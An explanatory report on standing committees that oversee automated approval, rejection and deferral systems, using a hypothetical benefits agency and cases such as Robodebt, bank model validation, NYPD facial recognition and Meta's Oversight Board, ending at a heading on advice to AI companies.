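# Standing committees that oversee automated approvals, rejections and deferrals

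## How automated decisions are made and what a standing committee would do

Banks, insurers, hospitals, benefit agencies, police forces and online platforms often have more cases than their staff can read. Many now use a decision algorithm, which is software that turns the facts of a case into a score or a rule result, and then into an approval, a rejection or a deferral. A deferral passes the case to a person or holds it until more evidence arrives. The operator is the organisation that runs the algorithm and acts on its results.

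A standing oversight committee is a lasting body that repeatedly reviews such an algorithm while it is in use and can change its settings or advise the operator to change them. Its four jobs are reviewing samples of decisions, hearing complaints, examining extreme cases, and adjusting the scores at which outcomes change. No known institution does all four with binding power. The evidence on whether such a committee could keep an algorithm working properly therefore comes from bodies that do only some of the four jobs, and some of these bodies review decisions made by people rather than machines.

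### Two thresholds, three outcomes

An automated system can give each application a risk score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a greater chance that the applicant does not qualify. A threshold is a score at which the outcome changes. With a single threshold, the software treats an application that only just crosses it the same as one far beyond it. With two thresholds, the software approves applications below the lower one and rejects those above the upper one, and people decide the rest. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes this arrangement in payment fraud, where analysts handle the transactions that score between the thresholds.

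A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 applications a year. Its algorithm automatically approves 70,000, rejects 10,000 and defers 20,000 to staff. The algorithm's lower threshold is 0.1 and its upper threshold is 0.8.

If the scores are calibrated, the agency can use them to estimate how many of these decisions are wrong. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) explains that when scores are calibrated, about 95 in 100 cases with a predicted probability of 95% belong to the predicted class. If the agency's approved applications have an average score of 0.02, then about 1,400 of those 70,000 people do not qualify. These are wrongful approvals, which the facts and rules did not support. If the rejected applications average 0.95, then about 500 of the 10,000 people turned away do qualify, and these are wrongful rejections.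 Both estimates are only as accurate as the calibration, which can fail without anyone at the agency noticing.

Many real agencies automate less than the invented one, and its 10,000 automatic rejections are the unusual part. Most of the stakeholders the OECD consulted about social security said a person still has to approve any result or decision. *När välfärden blir digital* (2026), from Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, describes machines mainly deciding cases that meet every condition, while staff handle those that deviate. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, goes further, but only with approvals. According to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, IRCC's tools approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications and leave the others to officers. The tools can neither refuse an application nor recommend a refusal.

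### What each outcome costs

In Muric and Minton's equations, each threshold controls one kind of error. For the agency, raising the lower threshold means more automatic approvals, more wrongful approvals and less work for staff, but does not change wrongful rejections. Lowering the upper threshold likewise reduces staff work but increases only wrongful rejections. Where to set the two thresholds depends on how bad each error is, and the University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* treats them as expressing tolerance for wrong acceptance and wrong rejection.

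An agency that defers more cases out of caution soon gains little from the extra reviews, and Muric and Minton give one reason why. Review helps most at a score of 0.5, where the algorithm is no better than a coin toss. At 0.02, a caseworker would confirm the automatic approval 49 times out of 50. In practice, scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, as they did in Muric and Minton's own record-matching system, so a wider deferral band soon fills with cases that the algorithm already gets right.

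Their equations also make the large assumption that the reviewer never errs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) drops this assumption and measures the burden of a deferral as the reviewer's time plus the expected harm from the reviewer's mistakes. By this measure, an uncertain case may not be worth deferring if the reviewer is tired, hurried or no better informed than the software.

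A deferral also makes the applicant wait. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration began to hold retirement, survivors' and some related claims made by telephone for three days to check them for fraud. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the checks slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25% and found two claims, out of more than 110,000, with a high probability of fraud. The agency dropped the hold the next month. The count leaves out any fraud that the checks missed, so Fortune (2025) went too far in treating a fraction of 1% as the true rate of phone fraud. The figures do support the conclusion that the hold delayed a great many people and turned up very few suspect claims.

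A deferral can also turn into a rejection that nobody records. The same US agency flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers in about a month because telephone requests to change bank details failed a security check. Up to 72% of the people concerned did not try again. The agency's spokesperson read this as a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate, but Nextgov/FCW pointed out that some may have come from real people who gave up.

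The burden of extra checks may also fall unevenly. Försäkringskassan stopped using a model that picked people out for benefit fraud investigations after scrutiny from journalists and the Swedish data protection authority, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In Canada, automated sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, according to a study reported in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. If so, a rule that only people may refuse applications protects applicants less than it appears to.

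### One year at the agency

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor a system, assess the risks against their goals, decide, intervene, and monitor again to see what the intervention did. A committee at the invented agency might complete this loop once a year.

The committee starts in January with a random audit. It draws files from last year's automatic approvals, automatic rejections and staff decisions, each with a known probability, and experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the first outcome. Because the probabilities are known, the committee can estimate error rates for all 100,000 decisions. The number of files it needs depends on how rare the errors are. The audit can also reveal that people the agency turned away did qualify. The agency seldom learns this otherwise, though it may learn in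 time that it paid someone who did not qualify. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the true outcome becomes known only for some decisions. Audits take staff time, and Deng counts each audit of an automated decision against the same capacity that handles deferred cases, so auditing 1,000 automatic decisions would add 5% to the caseload of 20,000.

In spring the committee turns to complaints. These come from people who were refused or kept waiting, and rarely from people who received money they were not owed. Suppose forty of the year's complaints come from seasonal workers, whose annual income the algorithm estimates from one month's payslip. The random sample might contain only two such files, too few for the committee to notice a pattern.

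The committee next reads extreme cases in full. These are decisions that someone has flagged for severe harm, unusual facts, or a strong conflict between the score and other evidence. For example, a family may have lost its home after an automatic rejection, or an applicant with a score of 0.9 may have bank statements and an employer's letter that both show she qualifies. Because these cases are not a random sample, the committee can't use them to estimate how often the algorithm errs, but one of them may reveal how it errs.

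By September the committee has to decide whether to move a threshold. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 automatic rejections had scores between 0.80 and 0.85, and that the audit suggests about 350 of those people qualified. The committee can raise the upper threshold to 0.85, which is called retuning because it changes the threshold but not the underlying model. Staff would then have 22,000 cases instead of 20,000, and if they decide well they would correct about 350 of the roughly 500 wrongful rejections. Everyone else in the queue may wait longer. The committee has to judge whether the change is worthwhile given its effects on people's lives and the agency's budget, because the audit results are not enough to settle that.

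Retuning the threshold won't correct the decisions about seasonal workers. The algorithm misreads their income, so no threshold applied to their scores will separate the deserving from the undeserving. The committee has to get the operator to change the calculation, or have these cases taken out of the automatic stream until it does.

The following year's audit looks separately at the cases between 0.80 and 0.85. It measures how many staff approved, how long those people waited, and whether a heavier caseload led to more mistakes elsewhere. Drift, a change over time in the cases or in how scores relate to outcomes, will make the results harder to interpret. If a large employer closes in the meantime, for example, a different population applies, and a fall in wrongful rejections may have nothing to do with the new threshold. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee the present error rate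 without some assumption about how fast that rate can change.

### Case review, audit and appeal

The staff who decide the 20,000 deferred applications also oversee the algorithm, in a sense. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, in which a person can correct or stop a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, which examines aggregate results and leads to recalibration, redesign or retraining, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The committee's work is mostly systemic, with some compliance work if it can order the operator to act. A clerk can raise the alarm about a case that worries her, but she never sees the 80,000 applications that the algorithm settles alone. Even if she is excellent at real-time oversight, she may be unable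 to notice that forty seasonal workers have had the same trouble, because their files went to different clerks or to none.

A one-off audit does reach them. It may use the same sampling method as the committee's January review, and apply it better, but it ends with a report on one period. If the operator ignores the findings, or retunes the system and makes matters worse, or the population changes, nobody is responsible for finding out. Assessment before launch has the same limit. IRCC assesses its tools before it introduces them, and names a committee of senior executives as the key oversight body for this. The department describes that committee's part in reviewing and approving new tools, but does not mention it sampling decisions, hearing complaints or moving thresholds afterwards.

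Unlike many committees, an appeal tribunal can replace a decision with a binding one of its own. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best evidence that this power may do little for the system as a whole. From 2015 the scheme raised debts against welfare recipients, mostly without human involvement, by spreading the income on their tax records evenly across fortnights. This income averaging produced debts that people with irregular work did not owe. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, an address by an Australian judge (Kyrou, 2024), reports that between 2016 and 2022 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis of income averaging and around 114 that accepted it. The tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings of this kind. The department neither appealed against them nor told the tribunal about them in later cases,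 and it continued the scheme until June 2020.

One of those rulings, in March 2017, held the method unlawful. Each successful appellant got a remedy, but the scheme kept using the method on other people. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports that the scheme carried out about 220,000 reviews of recipients before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the responsible departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or learning from them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes this finding at length.

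Australia nominally had a standing body that might have stopped the scheme. The Administrative Review Council was meant to keep the whole system of administrative decisions under review, but it lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget. Kyrou thinks a working Council would likely have publicly recommended ending the scheme. That is plausible, and a public recommendation would have been harder to hide than 431 private rulings. But the Council could only have made recommendations, and the government went ahead even though the department's own lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. A committee that could not make the operator act on its findings might have fared no better.

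People who study or run these systems disagree about who should oversee them and whether oversight is worthwhile. Some favour a committee inside the operator, because insiders have the files, know the work and can change a threshold quickly. Others want an independent board or public authority, because they think an operator with money or reputation at stake will not search hard for its own errors. Proposals such as Deng's procedure replace discretion with fixed statistical rules, under which the algorithm may approve or block cases only where the error estimated from recent random audits stays within a preset limit. Sceptics doubt that any oversight can make such systems acceptable, and fear that it will produce what Gaube and colleagues, citing the scholar Ben Green, call an illusion of control.

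## The case for a committee inside the organisation

The committee at the invented benefits agency did its year's work with information the agency already had. The agency's staff hold the scores, the files behind them, the complaints, and the record of what caseworkers did with each deferred application. They know that a fruit packer's payslip from August is a poor guide to her income in February. If the January audit goes badly, they can move the upper threshold in an afternoon, watch the queue, and move it back if the caseworkers can't cope. An outside board would have to ask for the files, learn what the codes mean, write a report and wait for a reply. Meanwhile, on the earlier figures, the software would wrongly reject about ten qualified people a week.

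Insiders can also run experiments. Because of selective labels, an organisation doesn't know what would have happened to the people its algorithm rejected, and the surest way to find out is to approve a few of them at random. A lender that grants 200 loans to applicants who fall just short of its threshold will learn how many of them repay. It will also lose money on some of the loans, and an outside body should not spend the lender's money without its consent.

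An internal committee is also accountable for the results of its decisions. If it sends 2,000 more cases to staff, it has to find the staff to review them. Outsiders can demand fewer wrongful rejections without considering who will read the extra files or who will wait longer because of them.

This is a good case, but it assumes that the operator wants to find all its errors, and often it wants to find only some. A bank that makes a bad loan loses money and sees the loss in its accounts. If it turns away a good borrower, it loses a little profit and never finds out. A benefits agency that turns away a qualified applicant saves money. Even insiders with perfect access may therefore search hard for wrongful approvals and barely look for wrongful rejections.

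### Banks and "effective challenge"

American banks have been checking their own models under a common framework since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered credit scores and all other quantitative models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a model's launch has the wrong incentives. A skilled junior analyst whom the head of lending can overrule has no influence.

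SR 11-7 also called for validation by people with some independence from those who built or used the model. Validators examined whether the model's design and assumptions made sense. They then monitored whether changes in products, customers or markets had made it unsuitable, and compared its predictions with what later happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. The bank should expect about 80 defaults, and if the defaults are independent, the number will seldom differ from that by more than 18. If 140 borrowers default, either the model is wrong about these people or something such as a local recession has affected them all at once. The bank can act faster than any outsider by suspending automatic approvals for people with that score while its modellers look for the cause.

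Under SR 11-7, banks were also to record when staff overrode a model's results and track how those overrides turned out. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model, the model probably needed rebuilding. The invented agency could apply the same test to its deferred cases, since caseworkers who keep deciding against the score have information that the algorithm lacks.

So banks have a serious version of two of the committee's four jobs, because they review results and can change thresholds. But they can compare predictions with outcomes only for loans they granted. SR 11-7 also described model risk mainly as harm to the bank through financial loss, bad business decisions or a damaged reputation. A validator could therefore follow it faithfully without asking how many refused applicants would have repaid.

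Banks don't normally publish their validation reports, so outsiders can't count how often a challenge led to a change, and it is hard for them to judge how well the arrangement worked. SR 11-7 does show that the regulators who relied most on internal review trusted insiders only if they had some distance from the model and enough standing to win an argument about it.

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued to its own banks as *SR 26-2* (2026). The new guidance keeps much of the old vocabulary, including validation, monitoring and the analysis of outcomes. But according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with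 more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out some decision algorithms. The OCC excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving, and said in April that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of them. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A program that rejects every applicant who has been in a job for less than six months may therefore need no validation, although it can turn away as many good borrowers as a badly fitted credit score.

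The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework. Many banks will probably keep their validators, because a bank wants to know if, say, 140 borrowers defaulted when it expected 80. It has much less reason to check its predictions about the applicants it refused.

### Hospitals that buy their algorithms

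In 2020 Stephanie Eaneff, Ziad Obermeyer and Atul Butte argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for "algorithmic stewardship" in hospitals. They modelled it on antimicrobial stewardship, in which a hospital team is responsible for how doctors use antibiotics and monitors prescribing and resistance over time. The comparison is apt because both antibiotics and prediction models can stop working after a hospital buys them, as the bacteria or the patients change. Someone has to keep monitoring them, and an individual doctor is badly placed to do it.

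In 2023, many US hospitals were using predictive models that they had not evaluated on their own data. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed that year's American Hospital Association survey of hospitals' information technology. Of the hospitals surveyed, 65% used predictive models. Among these, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and only 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a larger health system or had high operating margins were more likely to have evaluated them.

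Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital can evaluate a model without a committee, so the figures are little evidence of how well existing committees work. But they do weaken one premise of the case for an internal committee. Of the hospitals that used models, 79% got at least one from the supplier of their electronic health records. Such a hospital has its patients' data and knows its wards, but it may not know how the model computes its score or what data the supplier trained it on. It can still compare scores with outcomes, and can often choose the score that triggers an alert. If the model scores a whole class of patients wrongly, as the invented agency's algorithm does with seasonal workers, the hospital has to ask the supplier to fix it.

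Many of these models also only flag patients who may deteriorate, and a clinician decides what to do. A hospital with good doctors may be able to tolerate a mediocre alert, but when software rejects an applicant outright, nobody can catch a mistake before it affects her.

### A committee with a legal veto

The hospitals' arrangements are voluntary, but Medicare Advantage insurers must have a utilisation management committee if they use prior authorisation. These insurers are private companies that provide health cover under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Most of them use prior authorisation, which means that a doctor needs the insurer's agreement before giving certain treatments. Medicare pays the companies largely by the member, so a refused treatment usually leaves more money with the insurer. King & Spalding's *New Medicare Advantage Regulations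 Add Provider and Beneficiary Protections* explains that the government introduced the committee requirement in April 2023 in response to complaints and an inspector general's findings.

The rule is section 422.137 of the federal health regulations. The version in force in July 2026 appears under *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. The insurer's medical director leads the committee. Most members must be practising physicians from a range of specialties. At least one of them must have no ties to the insurer, and at least one must be an expert in the care of elderly or disabled people.

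Since January 1, 2024, an insurer may not use a policy for prior authorisation, or for otherwise managing the use of care, without the committee's approval. At least once a year, the members must review all these policies against Medicare's coverage decisions and current clinical guidelines, revise those that fall short, and drop requirements for services that no longer warrant them. They must also write down their reasons and give them to the government on request.

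This power partly acts as a threshold, because it determines which requests are reviewed. When a committee puts a knee operation on the prior authorisation list, every request for one goes to review, and if the committee later removes it, doctors can go ahead without asking. The committee at UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest of these insurers, approves both kinds of change, according to the company's *Utilization Management Program Description*. This control is crude because it treats every patient who needs the operation alike, but the insurer can't legally bypass the committee that exercises it.

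The committee approves the criteria, which a nurse or a program may then apply well or badly. Section 422.137 does not require it to look at the resulting decisions by sampling refusals, reading complaints or examining the worst cases, and does not mention software. A rule of April 2024 required the committee to compare, each year, the results of prior authorisation for members who were poor or disabled with the results for everyone else, and to publish the comparison. That duty, the only one that would have given the committee figures on actual refusals, is absent from the text in force in July 2026.

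CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, checks on the committee. Under its *Audit Protocol and Data Request Medicare Part C Utilization Management (UM)*, auditors take a sample of services and look for evidence that the committee approved the insurer's criteria before the insurer used them. An insurer could pass this test with dated minutes, which wouldn't show whether its denials were right. Appeals against insurers' denials are better evidence of that.

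### Keeping refusals for people

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, handles the operator's mixed motives in another way, by letting its tools clear applications but not refuse them. The only outright error the tools can make is a wrongful approval, which an immigration department already has good reason to look for.

It is also the easier kind to check. The department can take a random sample of the applications that the tool would clear, give them to officers who don't know the tool's result, and count the disagreements. If officers object to 12 in 1,000, they disagree with the tool on about 1.2% of cleared applications. Somebody senior still has to read those 12 files, because the officers may be wrong.

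But a blind check of cleared applications can't find qualified applicants whom the tool didn't clear and an officer then refused. To find them, the department would have to re-examine a sample of officers' refusals and ask whether the sorting had influenced them, because an officer who knows that the tool clears the easy cases may treat every file she receives as doubtful. The executives who approve IRCC's tools before launch would need this sample as much as the sample of cleared applications.

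New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, also automates the easy approvals. It renews some unemployment benefits automatically when a claimant meets all the criteria and nothing appears wrong. Where other organisations have a committee, the ministry's *Automated Decision-Making Standard* makes one person, the "business owner", accountable for each automated process at any given time. Before launch, the ministry must assess accuracy, bias and the risk that the process will deny people what they are due, and must agree how it will pay for and carry out regular monitoring. A compliance review follows at least every three years.

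The standard's rules on complaints are strong. People must have a way to challenge an automated decision, separate from the contact point for general enquiries. A person must handle the challenge and have the power to correct the decision and to consider facts that the software did not use. For the seasonal worker, this last power matters most, because a reviewer who could see only the one payslip would repeat the algorithm's mistake.

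Naming an owner also settles who answers for the result, which committees often leave unclear. However, the owner can accept risks that fall on claimants. If monitoring finds a fault, the ministry must either correct it as soon as practicable, with the owner "accepting all risks involved" until then, or add substantial human involvement to the process. Under the first option, a claimant could go without her benefit until the fault is corrected.

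The standard covers only automated decisions, and the ministry's definitions exclude decisions with substantial human involvement. A process too biased to run by itself can therefore fall outside the standard and its monitoring requirement once staff are substantially involved, although other ministry policies on privacy and human rights still apply. A committee should keep monitoring such a process, because staff who see a biased score may simply follow it.

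### A test in New York

The police are a hard case for internal oversight, because a wrongful match does little harm to the department but great harm to the person it arrests. Under its published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), the New York City Police Department (NYPD) uses facial recognition software to compare an image from an investigation with arrest and parole photographs and find people who look similar. The policy then requires case-by-case review, in which a second member of the team examines each possible match and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to detectives.

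On November 17, 2026 the city's inspector general for the police, who works in the separate Department of Investigation, published a report on the system. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says the inspector general found that the police largely complied with a 2020 city law requiring them to publish their policies on surveillance technology. The inspector general also found weaknesses in the facial recognition policies and procedures, with gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

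The report found that about a third of searches in the Intelligence Division lacked the supervisor's approval. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, puts the number of these searches at about 8,700, which is a third of 26,000. But the 26,000 are the analyses that a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, carried out in 2025. The 8,700 figure seems to come from applying one unit's share to another unit's total, so the share is the finding to rely on.

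A third of the searches lacked a supervisor's approval, which is bad because it shows that a unit can ignore a mandatory internal check on a large scale. The finding doesn't show that any of the matches were wrong, since a search without approval may still have produced the right person.

The case of Trevis Williams shows what may be at stake. Police arrested him in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and by his account the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and the court case continued for a time after his lawyers told prosecutors they had evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The Legal Aid Society, whose lawyers represented him, described the case in *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), an August letter asking the inspector general to investigate breaches of the department's policies.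 The society counts seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, but only among cases that reached its own lawyers.

Some years before the inspector general's report, the police defended their facial recognition software by saying that it had produced leads to murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people, according to FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*. It no doubt has, which is a reason to keep using it but has no bearing on whether a supervisor should look at the match first. At a city council hearing in February 2025, a deputy commissioner, Michael Gerber, said that the department takes its policies seriously but has not always followed them perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). That understates the problem of one division's missing approvals.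 A police spokesperson told The Chief only that the department was reviewing the new report.

Supporters of internal committees can give a better answer, which is that New York tested supervisors' approval of individual searches rather than a standing committee. A committee's job would have been to notice that approvals were missing, and a small sample would have been enough. If a third of searches lack approval, the chance that 20 chosen at random all have it is about 3 in 10,000 (two thirds to the power of 20). One person with access to the records could have found the problem in a morning. Outsiders have had much more trouble getting information. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, told FOX 5 NY that she waited more than two years, and needed a lawsuit, to get 3,700 pages about how the department edits the photographs it searches with.

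The answer is right that little work was needed, but this is a difficulty for the internal view. The department wrote the rule, employed the supervisors and held whatever records there were. Despite having every advantage that insiders are supposed to have, it was an inspector from another agency who brought the shortfall to the public's attention. A committee inside the department would have needed a standing duty to draw those 20 searches and report its findings to someone who cared about them. Gaps in record keeping would also have limited its work, because a committee can't sample searches that nobody logged.

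The inspector general also could not order the police to fix problems, only recommend changes. The office's annual report, OIG-NYPD (2026), covers 275 recommendations to the police from 2015 to 2025. The department had fully implemented 159, accepted 53 in part or in principle, and rejected 47.

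## The case for an independent board or public authority

An inspector from another agency reported the New York police's missing approvals, which the police could have found themselves. People who favour independent oversight expect outsiders to report problems that insiders don't, even when the insiders are honest and able, because an operator often gains from one of the two kinds of error.

Suppose the invented benefits agency pays each successful applicant $5,000 a year. Its 500 or so wrongful rejections then save it about $2.5 million a year, which it would have to pay out if a staff committee found them all. This incentive can weaken the audit of rejections even if nobody behaves badly. The agency might check 100 rejections but 1,000 approvals, or postpone the audit of rejections from January to June because the year is busy, and nobody on staff would have a reason to object. The 500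 applicants would have a reason, but most of them can't tell that the software was wrong about them.

An outside reviewer doesn't share in the operator's savings. It can also publish findings that the operator would rather not disclose, and compare operators. If forty hospitals buy the same prediction model and each treats five patients a year with a rare condition, a single hospital is unlikely to notice if the model fails these patients. A reviewer with records from all forty could examine 200 such cases a year.

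However, an independent board has its own incentives. If it is blamed for harms it misses but not for the length of the queue, it may ask for more deferrals than necessary. It also needs funding, and the operator is the obvious source.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions, some made by software and some by people, about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's software leaves most posts up, removes some and passes others to human reviewers, so it approves, rejects and defers much as the benefits agency does. The Board does two of a standing committee's four jobs, hearing complaints and examining hard cases, and can advise on the other two.

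The company, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018. People inside the company had acknowledged that groups of executives should not make such consequential decisions on their own, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. Board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the company had committed more money to the trust to secure the Board's operations through 2028. Meta can't take money back from the trust if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to commit more, and no other company contributes. An article in Just Security calls this dependence a vulnerability but says it has not compromised the Board's independence. That may be right, since the Board often rules against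 Meta. But if members ever softened their advice as a funding decision approached, outsiders would struggle to detect it.

Under the Board's charter, Meta chose the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other original members. Since then, a committee of members has picked new members, whom the trustees formally appoint. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how she decides cases.

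Users can appeal to the Board only after they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process. The Board then chooses which cases to take, and Meta can refer others to it. By July 2026 it had issued more than 200 decisions, or about three a month. In 2022 the Board said that Meta made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes daily. The Board could not noticeably reduce that number by deciding cases one at a time. Its cases also do not show Meta's error rate, because it picks them for their difficulty and importance.

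According to the Oversight Board (2024), its decisions on individual cases bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. The Board can also require a warning screen on a post that stays up. Meta must reply publicly to the Board's recommendations on rules and enforcement but does not have to follow them, so the Board can order a photograph restored but cannot make Meta change the software that removed it.

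### A photograph about breast cancer

In October 2020 a woman in Brazil posted an image on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed nipples. Instagram's software removed the post for nudity, although the company's rules allowed nudity for this purpose. The software did not recognise the words "breast cancer", written on the image in Portuguese.

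After the Board took the case, the company admitted the mistake, restored the post and argued that nothing remained to decide. The Board disagreed and overturned the original removal in January 2021. It was right to continue, because an operator that can end a case by correcting one decision can keep the faulty software running for everyone else. The Australian government did this when it continued Robodebt without appealing the tribunal's rulings.

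The Board asked the company to get better at reading text within images and to let people appeal automated decisions to a human reviewer. It also asked the company to continuously audit a statistically representative sample of automated removals internally, so that it could reverse mistakes and learn from them. This audit would be like the benefits committee's January audit, except that it would cover rejections and the company would carry it out at an outsider's request.

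Meta did act on the first request. It improved Instagram's detection of breast cancer content, and the Board later reported that over 30 days in early 2023 the changes sent about 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed, turning automatic rejections into deferrals. That is a large effect from a case about one photograph, although the figure doesn't include how many of the posts the reviewers then left up.

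The request for an audit was less successful. Meta replied that it already did this work, but the Board noted in later decisions that Meta had published nothing to demonstrate it. Meta may well have been sampling its removals all along, but an outsider who can only make requests cannot check.

### Cross-check

Cross-check is Meta's system for giving some posts extra human review before removing them. When software or a reviewer finds that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, Meta usually takes it down at once. A post covered by cross-check normally stays up while more people review it. Meta keeps a list of users who get this treatment automatically, including politicians, news organisations and business partners. Ranking software selects most of the other posts.

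There is a good reason to give listed users' posts extra review before removing them. If Meta wrongly removes a news organisation's report on a massacre, the mistake does more harm than most. But the extra review defers the decision in favour of whoever is on the list, and anyone a listed user abuses has to wait for it. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the scale of the system in September 2021, and Meta then asked the Board for advice.

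Meta had told the Board that cross-check served the company's human rights commitments. In its December 2022 opinion, the Board found that the system appeared more directly structured to satisfy business concerns, and that Meta had not tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and a post can reach most of its audience in less time.

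This is the strongest argument for independent oversight. The company had the data and staff to find all of this out, but it had no reason to examine a deferral system that favored its business partners.

Meta replied to 33 recommendations in 2023. It labelled 12 "implementing fully" and 15 "implementing in part", refused five, and said it would assess the feasibility of one.

In one of the recommendations Meta accepted in full, the Board told the company not to run cross-check with a backlog, and not to clear the backlog by raising the score at which its ranking software selects posts for review. The second condition is shrewd because an operator under pressure to shorten a queue can always do so by deferring fewer cases, even as its decisions get worse.

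Meta also agreed to publish each year the number of accounts that benefit from what it calls technical corrections. These automatically block enforcement, for example when Meta's spam detector keeps flagging a reputable publisher for posting often. In this report's terms, they are automatic approvals for named users. The Board had asked that two teams with separate reporting lines approve the corrections, and that Meta never apply them to the most severe violations.

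Meta had a fair objection on some points. The Board suggested that where reviewers seldom overturned the original finding for a type of violation or a language, Meta should act faster on similar posts. Meta said it would study the overturn rates but not let them shape new decisions, because that could create an assumption of guilt before anyone had looked at the post. The Board's idea also overlooks that reviewers who don't know a language well may rarely overturn anything in it, in which case a low rate would be a sign of bad review.

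The refusals are harder to defend as a group. Meta would not publicly mark the accounts of politicians and business partners on its lists, or warn people who reported such accounts that the decision might take longer. It argued that this would expose those accounts to targeting and help people game the system. It also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts gained while they waited for review. It gave little reason for this beyond having no plans to share such data, and pointed to a future report without promising what it would contain. The delay does harm through those views, and without the figures nobody outside Meta can judge whether cross-check protects more people than it harms.

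The Board wanted Meta to keep business considerations out of decisions on posts of public importance. Meta accepted this in part, and wrote that "business considerations will always be inherent to our overall business operations". People who argue for an outside board start from the same premise.

### Counting the advice Meta takes

Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) give the latest adoption figure, roughly 75% in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. The Board's home page lists 60% of more than 250 recommendations as "implemented or in progress". The two percentages need not conflict, because the totals differ and Meta can agree to a recommendation before it starts to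 implement it.

By its own labels, Meta adopted 27 of the Oversight Board's 33 cross-check recommendations in whole or in part (82%), but those labels can overstate what it agreed to do. The Board recommended that more than one employee approve each addition to the cross-check lists. Meta said that this would cost too much and offered regular audits and quality checks instead, yet it labelled the recommendation "implementing in part". The Board also asked for a way for outside researchers to obtain data about the system. Meta labelled that recommendation "implementing fully", though it undertook only to "evaluate possible solutions".

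New York's inspector general for the police has a similar record, with the department accepting 77% of that office's recommendations at least in part or in principle. Two outside bodies that can only give advice have therefore each had about three quarters of it accepted in some form. But the operator still chooses which quarter to ignore, and the cross-check refusals suggest that it will reject recommendations to disclose information that would embarrass it.

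Scholars with no seat on the Board credit it with real achievements. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, criticizes some aspects of the Board but finds that it achieved meaningful independence from Meta and brought about meaningful reforms to the company's moderation. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, compares the Board with the dispute bodies that European Union law provides for users and concludes that the Board has increased transparency and influenced Meta's policies.

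### Advice from the Board's members to AI companies

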